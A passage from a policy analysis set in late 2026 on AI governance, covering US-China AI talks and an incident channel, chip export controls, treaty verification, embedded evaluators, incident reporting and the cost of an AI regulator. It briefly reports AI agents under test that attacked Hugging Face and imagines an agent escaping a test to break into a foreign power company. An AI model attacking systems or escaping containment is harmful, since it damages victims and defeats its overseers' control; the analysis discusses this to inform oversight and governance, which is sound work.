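The White House replaced Cairncross on 19 November, a week after the Microsoft outage. His successor, Kirsten Davies, was the Pentagon's chief information officer and had worked on cybersecurity at companies such as Unilever and Siemens. An anonymous source told ABC News that Trump thought Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job" (*White House replaces national cyber director amid widespread tech outages*, 2026).

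The complaint was reasonable. Cairncross had spent much of his career at the Republican National Committee, and senators had questioned his lack of cyber experience before they confirmed him. But he was just as inexperienced when Trump nominated him, so his credentials can't explain why he lost the job that week.

The outages may explain the timing of Cairncross's removal. The government was facing criticism over its handling of cyber threats, and Democrats said it had been slow to explain the failures and at times too deferential to technology companies. But Engadget's *The Trump administration has replaced its cybersecurity chief* notes that it is not clear how the outages led to his removal. The change of chief of staff is another possible explanation, since replacing Cairncross was reportedly one of Miller's first tasks. Cairncross had also clashed with other officials and with people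 in the industry over how to increase oversight of AI models without burdensome rules. Any of these could have mattered, and the accounts come mostly from anonymous sources. Cairncross said he was proud of his work to strengthen American cybersecurity.

Cairncross's removal corrected none of the year's known failures, since nobody has suggested that he misconfigured the FAA's router or delayed a report from an AI developer. A more experienced successor could still improve the government's response to the next incident. On the day he left, senators were questioning Michael LoSapio, Trump's choice to run CISA, about proposals to cut the agency's budget and staff.

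### Where each response held or broke

None of the four cases clearly favours the late-but-forceful position so far. This is only weak evidence against it, because its supporters expect governments to wait for something worse than attacks that did limited damage and outages that lasted hours or days. If the Super Intelligence Force recommends in February that reporting incidents be a legal duty, and Congress passes such a law soon afterwards, the July attack will seem to have started a forceful response. The judgements in the table cover events up to early December.

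| Case | Where the response held | Where it broke | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Noticing and understanding: AISI published findings within six days | Deciding: the developer, not a government, held the model back | Adaptation, weakly |
| Medicare portal, June | None of the five steps, on the known dates | Noticing: the government received a report after 84 days | No adults |
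| Hugging Face, July | Noticing by the victim, which went public within five days | Noticing by OpenAI, which took nine days; deciding, with no new federal law after 144 days | No adults |
| US outages, November | Deciding and carrying out: a ground stop within 18 minutes and calls to banks within minutes | Correcting: flaws appear faster than organisations can safely fix them | Adaptation, for familiar emergencies |

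## Whether rival states can act together

Australia has no frontier developer, so no rule for Australian companies could have kept an AI system out of its Medicare portal in June 2026. The United States and China have more control because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, but each government can restrain only its own. If either government stopped its companies from training a dangerous model, its citizens could still be harmed by one that a company in the other country trained.

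### Why the strongest states hold back

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, described this problem in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a 2023 essay for Just Security. He argued that the more power an actor has over AI, the less interest it has in regulating it. A small country that passes strict rules mostly loses business, because companies can build elsewhere. A large country could enforce strict rules, but it fears giving the lead to its rival. The earlier model of two developers also applies to two governments, except that there is no legislature above them to punish cheating.

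Chesterman proposed an international agency for AI, modelled on the IAEA, through which states would share the benefits of the technology and promise not to turn it into a weapon. He acknowledged obstacles. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI weapons may be neither expensive to build nor hard to hide. The leading AI companies have no seat in organisations that states designed for themselves. Diplomats also negotiated the IAEA while people still felt the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the July attack on Hugging Face was not comparable to those bombings.

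One part of Chesterman's argument needs adjusting for 2026. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China has enormous leverage over AI, so Chesterman's theory implies that Xi should have been reluctant too. Xi may be sincerely worried, but a country that is behind also gives up less by slowing down. A government's interest in limits therefore probably depends on how far ahead or behind it is, as well as on its power. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

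### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI but made no decisions and issued no joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024). In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

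Later that month, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments said they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

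The table compares the two governments' accounts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the September statements, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the Chinese state news agency's account of the November meeting.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
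| Dialogue, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November | What the talks should produce |
| Incident channel, September | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" | What counts as an incident, who answers and what happens next |
| Guardrails, November | "Joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks | Content, timetable and verification |
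| Military AI, November | No major military operation without a human | AI should always remain under human control | What "major" and "involved" mean, and how to check |

The September agreement is firmer than the November commitments because both governments put it in writing in almost the same words. One difference is that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement calls it AI. The November commitments rest mostly on remarks by Trump and Bessent. Xi's call for human control is compatible with them, but it is a general principle rather than a promise about guardrails or military operations. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted just after the meeting that the White House had not yet published its account.

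Trump also told other leaders at the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. This need not contradict the guardrails, since two governments can agree on rules without creating a world regulator, but it does limit what the talks can become. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had said in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

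The military understanding appears to go further than the one reached in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers every "major" operation, but a human can take part in a decision without having much influence on it. An officer who approves 500 targets in an hour has about seven seconds for each. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Inspectors could not easily verify compliance, because an army could remove the approval step with a software update after they left.

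The understanding could still hold, since no general wants to lose control of his own forces. Brookings (2026) likewise says that its unofficial talks with Tsinghua University on AI and national security have lasted because of mutual interest rather than trust.

### How an incident channel could help

Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and have to decide whether the American government had ordered it. A Tsinghua expert quoted by the newsletter *AI Safety in China* warns that governments could misread a malfunction in this way. An early call to explain the accident and identify the agent's computers would help Chinese engineers shut it out, and might prevent retaliation.

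But the American government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, American officials would have had nothing useful to report for those nine days, even with a good telephone line. The channel therefore depends on how well developers monitor their own systems and how quickly they tell their government. Chinese officials would also have to believe the message, even though a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident too.

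In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the United States and China were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings and expected to compare how they test advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). But public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Neither government appears to have published results from the session due that month.

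### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, as Trump left for China, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close a gap in its export controls. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could rent computing power from data centres that had them in countries such as Malaysia. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.

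That is very little by the standards of frontier AI. Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Sites that share work count as one, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading one training run over several buildings. It could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites and use them to run models it had already trained.

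The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump had held back tougher limits, explaining, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there".

The United States has had trouble enforcing even the controls it can impose without other countries' consent. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department promised in early 2025 to replace an older global licensing rule but did nothing until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

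People disagree about whether export controls on chips help or hurt the safety talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Domino Theory, thinks that presenting Chinese progress as illicit makes technical cooperation harder. In the same article, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby suggests that Washington consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes leaving export controls out of the talks and limiting the talks to an exchange of technical methods.

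Keeping the subjects apart makes sense for an incident channel, which benefits both sides and requires little of either. But China would probably want something in return for a limit on training frontier models. The obvious offer is chips, but more chips would also make the limit easier to break. Export controls on chips do have one clear safety benefit. The further behind Chinese developers are, the longer American developers can pause without losing their lead, if they choose to use the time that way.

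That benefit may shrink. Bessent says China is ordering few of the chips it can legally buy because it is building its own, though he thinks China is probably many years behind. Washington can't use export licences to control chips made in China, and inspectors would find them harder to count.

### What the United Nations and the testing institutes can do

The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every country. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed it on 23 September 2026, the week of Xi's visit to Washington. A briefing can alert governments that have no frontier developers to a danger, but it creates no obligations. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council can't impose a limit on either of them. The Baruch Plan tried to avoid this problem for nuclear weapons.

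The UN also has a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and are to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits every year. This could give governments a shared account of the facts, which matters when officials suspect that another country's warnings are self-serving. But the panel deals only with civilian AI, can't demand access to a model, and can't tell governments what to do. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections.

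In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched a network of national testing institutes. The institutes have tested models together and compared their methods. This is useful because two institutes can get different results from the same model if they set up their tests differently. But the network has no more power over developers than its members do. It could not get AISI the models that the White House withheld in September.

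China was not one of the ten founders and has been building its own group. In Shanghai in July 2026, it announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones (Asia Times, 2026). If the two groups use separate tests, each could declare its own models safe. The talks between Washington and Beijing are therefore the best current opportunity to get Chinese and American testers to compare results.

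### What verification would have to show

An incident channel needs almost no verification, but to verify a limit on training, each government would have to know who in the other country is training what, and on which chips.

If an H100 again runs at 40% of its top speed, a secret training run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips for three months, or 8,000 for a year. In a country with a million such chips, inspectors would have to account for nearly 97% of them to rule out the three-month run, and for more than 99% to rule out the year-long one. Large runs are hard to hide physically. Thirty-two thousand H100s and their cooling would use roughly 45 megawatts, and satellites can detect a data center that large, though not whether its computers are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions.

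Chips can already be located to some extent. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip answers with a secret code, and the computer times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within five milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software for data centres. But someone can know that a chip is in Malaysia without knowing whether a Chinese company is renting it.

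Researchers have proposed a way to check what a chip has been doing. A developer saves copies of a model at regular points during training, together with a record of the data it used. Inspectors then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether they get the same result. If a developer had faked 5% of its records, inspectors who repeated 50 stretches would catch it about 92% of the time. But they would need the model and its training data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. The Chatham House paper cites the fear of exposing such secrets as a reason why China can't accept inspectors.

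*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identified six largely independent ways to detect violations, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still catch a violation. The paper concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

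Both governments would also have to trust the verification equipment. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions. A verification device would openly do some of what those officials feared, so each side would need to be able to take it apart and examine it.

The November chip rule is a modest practical step that requires suppliers to find out who uses a data centre and who owns those customers. A data centre's refusal to provide this information counts as a warning sign. A treaty would need similar records, but they would have to cover data centres in both the United States and China and be open to inspectors from both countries.

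Such a system might have to cover more than the leading developers. MIRI's draft treaty of 2025 would require monitoring of any group of computers with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At about $30,000 each, those chips cost about half a million dollars, so the rule would also cover many universities.

### How to tell whether the talks are working

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that American and Chinese officials can keep talks on AI risk going if they meet regularly, stick to a narrow subject and both see some value in it. One precedent they use is a 1998 agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. It is a useful precedent, but it also shows that talks can stop during a dispute, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House,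 Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

A good first sign that rival states can act together would be an AI channel that stays open through a quarrel over chips or Taiwan. Another would be a warning from one government about an accident at one of its own companies before the victim had noticed anything. Such a warning would embarrass the government that gave it, so it would be a real concession. Outsiders might not hear of it for months, but they could check sooner whether the two countries had named officials to take calls at any hour, agreed on what counts as an incident and practised with an invented one.

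The guardrails would mean more if both countries required developers to test for the same dangers before releasing a model. Each could enforce this under its own law, without foreign inspectors, and the two governments could compare results on models that anyone can download. The best evidence that the two countries can act together would be a limit that stopped a leading company in each from doing something profitable, and nothing announced so far comes close.

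Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Defining an incident and naming people to answer the phone would take a few pages and no new technology, so they couldn't blame the difficulty of verification if they hadn't done it by then.

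## What adequate governance would require

Naming someone to answer the phone in an AI emergency is about the least a government could do to prepare. How much more it needs to do depends on how dangerous AI is and how much warning people get, so the three positions imply very different standards.

### Three standards

People who expect institutions to adapt want effective sector regulators and the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Developers would have to report harmful events, but nobody would need permission to train a model.

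People who expect a late but forceful response need more, because a government can't recruit and train inspectors in the middle of a crisis. They need an agency that already has staff and access to models, and a plan for who may do what in an emergency. The agency's strongest powers could stay unused until then.

MIRI's standard is much higher. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon. They think developers would have to give a superintelligent system the right goals on the first critical try, with little chance to learn from failures. Under MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, the United States and China would therefore lead a coalition whose members banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the size at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could go ahead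 if inspectors monitored them. Members would move their larger groups of AI chips to monitored sites and restrict research that makes powerful AI easier to build. People could keep using existing models.

These standards differ mainly because people start from different estimates of the risk. If people would tolerate Aaronson's 2%, those who estimate the risk at 4% need institutions that halve it, which good testing might do. Those who estimate it at 90% need institutions that remove about 98% of it, and it is hard to see how testing alone could do that.

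In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei takes a position between these two. He wants an agency like the FAA to regulate today's frontier models, which he compares to cars, aircraft and drugs. But he accepts that models may later resemble nuclear material, and that harsher rules may then be necessary. In November he listed five elements of a good law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

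The three standards share their first steps, since sector regulators, crisis teams and treaty inspectors all need to know what developers are building.

### Seeing inside the developers

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer without being its employees. Someone who tests a finished model might learn that it is good at hacking. An embedded evaluator might also learn that engineers had switched off a monitoring tool because it slowed down training.

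Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier groups get more information and can publish without permission. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's, and in October METR was the only group in it.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, looks weaker. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that four outside organisations will see some internal models and training processes. According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo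 Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In October OpenAI fired three employees. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the evaluators will learn less, whatever access their contracts give them.

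Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, and *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. More than 100 researchers, including Hinton, signed a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with a developer, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (The Straits Times). Anthropic says funding for the evaluations should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

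METR takes no money from AI companies, but a developer can still limit what METR tells the public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote of METR's November report that "we redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his explanation that the details could help others go faster. This is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a government inspector.

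American nuclear plants have a stronger arrangement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every site. They can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice, and the owner cannot choose or dismiss them. They normally have to leave a site after seven years so they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. A law could give AI inspectors similar rights and punish them for leaking trade secrets.

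### Reporting incidents

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Amodei wants prompt reports about hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. Nuclear operators, by contrast, must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and its operations centre is open day and night.

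A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer doesn't notice the incident, so the law would also have to require monitoring and punish a company that should have known. But heavy punishment gives people a reason to hide mistakes. American aviation partly solves this by letting pilots and mechanics report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before the FAA sees the reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty. A similar system for AI could collect warnings from engineers whose employers would rather not disclose problems.

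Whoever received the reports would also have to warn victims, including those abroad.

### Testing by outsiders

The FRONTIER Act would leave most testing to government-licensed private organisations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, says these competing verifiers would judge whether a developer had adequately reduced catastrophic risk. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice. An earlier draft of the Act required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

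Mandatory independent audits are one of the more popular ideas in AI policy. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports them. According to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates already favour outside audits.

Private inspection has worked before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars, medical devices and many other products. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recommends this model but also describes how such arrangements can fail. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions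 in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, the verifiers have a reason to compete by being lenient. A government could instead assign the verifiers and pay them from fees collected from all developers.

Government testing has its own conflict of interest. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the secret standard for which models need review and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers for funding.

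Even independent testers have to work with immature science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn from tests how a model will behave in other settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). This is a good reason to examine companies as well as models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of developers' safety and security practices. For example, an auditor can check whether a developer properly isolates its test computers, even if nobody can predict what a model would do outside them.

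Mowshowitz doubts that such reviews will have much force. He doesn't know how to write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game.

### The power to stop a model

Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, but only over the four dangers he wants developers to report, and with protection against political favouritism. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce act only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before that point.

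Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which she has not yet turned into a bill. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter smaller ones. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Executives would have to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their companies were safe and complied with the rules. The framework would also stop companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them.

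The quarterly certificates are a good idea, because an executive who might go to prison has a reason to ask engineers difficult questions. The charters look less suitable, because companies would renew them only every ten years, long enough for METR's time horizon to double 30 times at its recent pace. Having Congress approve each large company would also invite members to reward friends and punish critics. And the framework doesn't define what counts as an AI company.

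Any power to stop a model should cover training and internal use as well as release, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. A regulator could first order more tests, then restrict what the developer's staff may do with the model, and stop the training run only if those steps failed.

The NRC has used this kind of power without waiting for an accident. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Both reactors stayed off for more than two years. To do the same, an AI regulator would need to see how a developer's staff behave and be willing to cost the company a great deal of money.

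### Emergency plans and rehearsals

Chatham House and RAND both want governments to have crisis plans for AI. A useful plan would specify who can tell a cloud company to cut off an escaped agent, who calls the victims, and who decides that it is safe to reconnect. Those people would have to practise. Since the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants have had to hold exercises with state and local officials, normally every two years, while federal evaluators watch.

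A first AI exercise could replay the July attack. Officials would start with only what Hugging Face knew on the first day, and the organisers would measure how long the officials took to reach the right person at OpenAI.

Rehearsals help only if somebody fixes the problems they reveal. In 2019 the US health department ran a series of exercises simulating a flu pandemic that began in China. Officials were unsure which agency was in charge, and they found that the country would run short of medical supplies. The same problems appeared a few months later, when Covid-19 arrived.

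### Hiring quickly

American bank regulators can set their own pay scales, and they pay more than most federal agencies. Congress could give an AI regulator the same freedom and let it skip the usual hiring competition. New staff could start on unclassified work while waiting for security clearance. The agency could also borrow people from the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends.

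Quick hiring makes conflicts of interest more likely, because the best candidates often come from the developers. Koivula and Tlaie warn that former employees may hold shares they can't sell for some time. The regulator could keep new recruits off work involving their old employers and make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected. But each rule would put off some good candidates.

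### Checking the regulator

In the United States, the FAA writes the safety rules for aircraft, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. The board can therefore blame the FAA for a crash without blaming itself. A similar board for AI could investigate serious incidents and say whether the regulator had missed warning signs.

Agencies can sometimes review themselves honestly too. Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve published a critical report on its own supervision of the bank. The bank had 31 open warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had noticed many of the problems but were too slow to force the bank to fix them. Even an AI regulator with excellent staff could have some of the same delay.

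Outside reviewers usually can't make an agency follow their advice, as the long wait for a combustible dust standard showed, but requiring the agency to respond can make the advice harder to ignore. The US Secretary of Transportation must respond formally to the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations within 90 days, and an AI regulator could have the same duty.

### What inspection would cost

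The figures below are approximate and mostly date from early 2025. They show what the United States spends on regulators that do comparable work.

| Regulator | Staff | Annual budget | Main source of money | How it oversees companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 2,800 | $940 million | Fees from the nuclear industry | Inspectors live near each plant and work there |
| FDA drug programme | More than 5,000 | $2.4 billion | Fees from drug companies | Reviewers judge the evidence before a drug goes on sale |
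| FAA aviation safety | More than 7,000, including 1,400 in aircraft certification | $1.8 billion | Taxes on air travel | Engineers approve designs but delegate many checks to manufacturers |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | 3,500 | $1.2 billion | Fees from banks | Examiners work at the largest banks all year |

The FDA shows how company fees can pay for a faster regulator. Drug companies have paid for reviews since 1992, and the fee for a new drug with clinical data is now more than $4 million. The money let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return it aims to decide most standard applications within ten months of accepting them. The deadlines may have made some reviews worse. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, though FDA staff disputed the analysis.

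An AI regulator could be much smaller than any of these agencies because it would have few companies to inspect. The next table estimates the staff needed to inspect six developers continuously. All the numbers are assumptions for illustration.

| Work | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection inside developers | 20 inspectors at each of six developers | 120 |
| Central testing | Slightly more technical staff than AISI has | 120 |
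| Incident desk | Three people on duty at all times, each working 32 hours a week after leave and training | 16 |
| Investigation and enforcement | 40 investigators and lawyers | 40 |
| Management and support | One person for every four in the other groups | 74 |
| Total | | 370 |

If each person costs $400,000 a year, including benefits, offices and security, the staff would cost $148 million. If each developer also produces four major models a year, and testing each one costs $2 million in computing, that adds $48 million, for a total of $196 million a year. With ten inspectors at each developer and a cost of $300,000 per person, the total falls to about $137 million. With 60 inspectors and $600,000 per person, it rises to about $450 million.

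The middle estimate is about 20 times CAISI's budget but only a fifth of the NRC's. Split among six developers, it comes to about $33 million each. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, or about $200 million a year, according to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). So the industry could easily pay for such a regulator. Recruiting 240 inspectors and testers would be harder, since AISI has a little over 100 technical staff after three years.

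The estimate doesn't cover resilience work, such as repairing hospital software, or inspections of foreign data centres under a treaty, and either could cost far more.

### Objections to a strong regulator

Many people worry that the industry would end up controlling its regulator. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves, and notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race he wants to slow. The FRONTIER Act would vary its duties with a developer's size to avoid favouring large developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether revenue-based exemptions spare them the costs.

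Developers currently choose most of their outside evaluators and decide what those evaluators may see. The industry could capture a public regulator, but one with guaranteed fees, inspectors who rotate between companies and a duty to publish its decisions would be harder to influence than evaluators the developers choose themselves.

Inspection can also make people feel safer than they are. About 110 federal examiners reportedly worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the steel lid of the reactor. NRC inspectors had been stationed there for years, and the agency had recently let the owner postpone an inspection. Six METR employees at Anthropic are bound to miss things too.

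These failures are a reason not to treat a clean inspection as proof of safety. Inspectors should publish what they did not check as well as what they did. Amodei argues that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from being sued, and Mowshowitz quotes and supports this argument. The threat of lawsuits would give developers a reason to look for dangers that inspectors missed.

A regulator that can stop any model would have great power over the economy, and a president could use that power against companies that criticised him. Dividing the work between several bodies and letting courts quickly review each order would reduce this risk. To limit political control, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners, no more than three from one party. But Trump fired one of them in June 2025, so this protection is weaker than it looks.

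Still, the government is involved in these decisions even without a regulator. American officials already review models against secret standards, and in 2026 they kept some models from AISI without a public process. A law could replace some of this discretion with published limits. The objection to a regulator applies with more force to MIRI's treaty, which would require much more power than a domestic regulator would, including control over where people keep large numbers of chips.

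Delay can also cause deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, slowing AI could mean more people die just before a cure arrives.

How much the public loses from a delay depends on the kind of delay. A 60-day review makes the public wait 60 days for each model, but the developer can train the next one in the meantime, so the delays don't add up. The loss from a halt grows every year it lasts. Someone who shares MIRI's estimate of the danger should accept that loss, but it would be very hard to justify for someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand.

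### The state of things in December 2026

The new Democratic majorities in Congress could soon fill some of the gaps below, although Lau and colleagues say the form of that effort is still unclear. They think states may move faster, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments.

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility inside developers | Voluntary evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI; the EU can demand information | A right for American inspectors to enter, read and ask questions |
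| Incident reporting | Legal duties in the EU and California, and in New York from January 2027 | A federal duty in the United States and a reliable way to warn foreign victims |
| Independent testing | AISI tests with developers' consent; American officials hold voluntary reviews of up to 30 days | Compulsory tests, public standards and testers whom developers don't choose |
| Authority to stop a model | The EU can restrict a model's sale | A clear American power that covers training and internal use |
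| Emergency plans | An American task force, a British unit for rogue agents and an agreed US–China incident channel | Agreed definitions, named contacts and any public sign of a joint rehearsal |
| Fast hiring | More than 100 technical staff at AISI, few at CAISSI | Competitive pay and quicker security clearance |
| Review of the regulator | Legislators and public auditors can ask questions | An independent board that investigates AI incidents |
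| Resilience, for the adaptation position | Britain has used AI to find weaknesses in government systems | Money and staff to fix them, especially in hospitals and at CISA |
| An enforceable halt, for MIRI's position | A draft treaty | Agreement between the United States and China, inspectors and a record of where the chips are |
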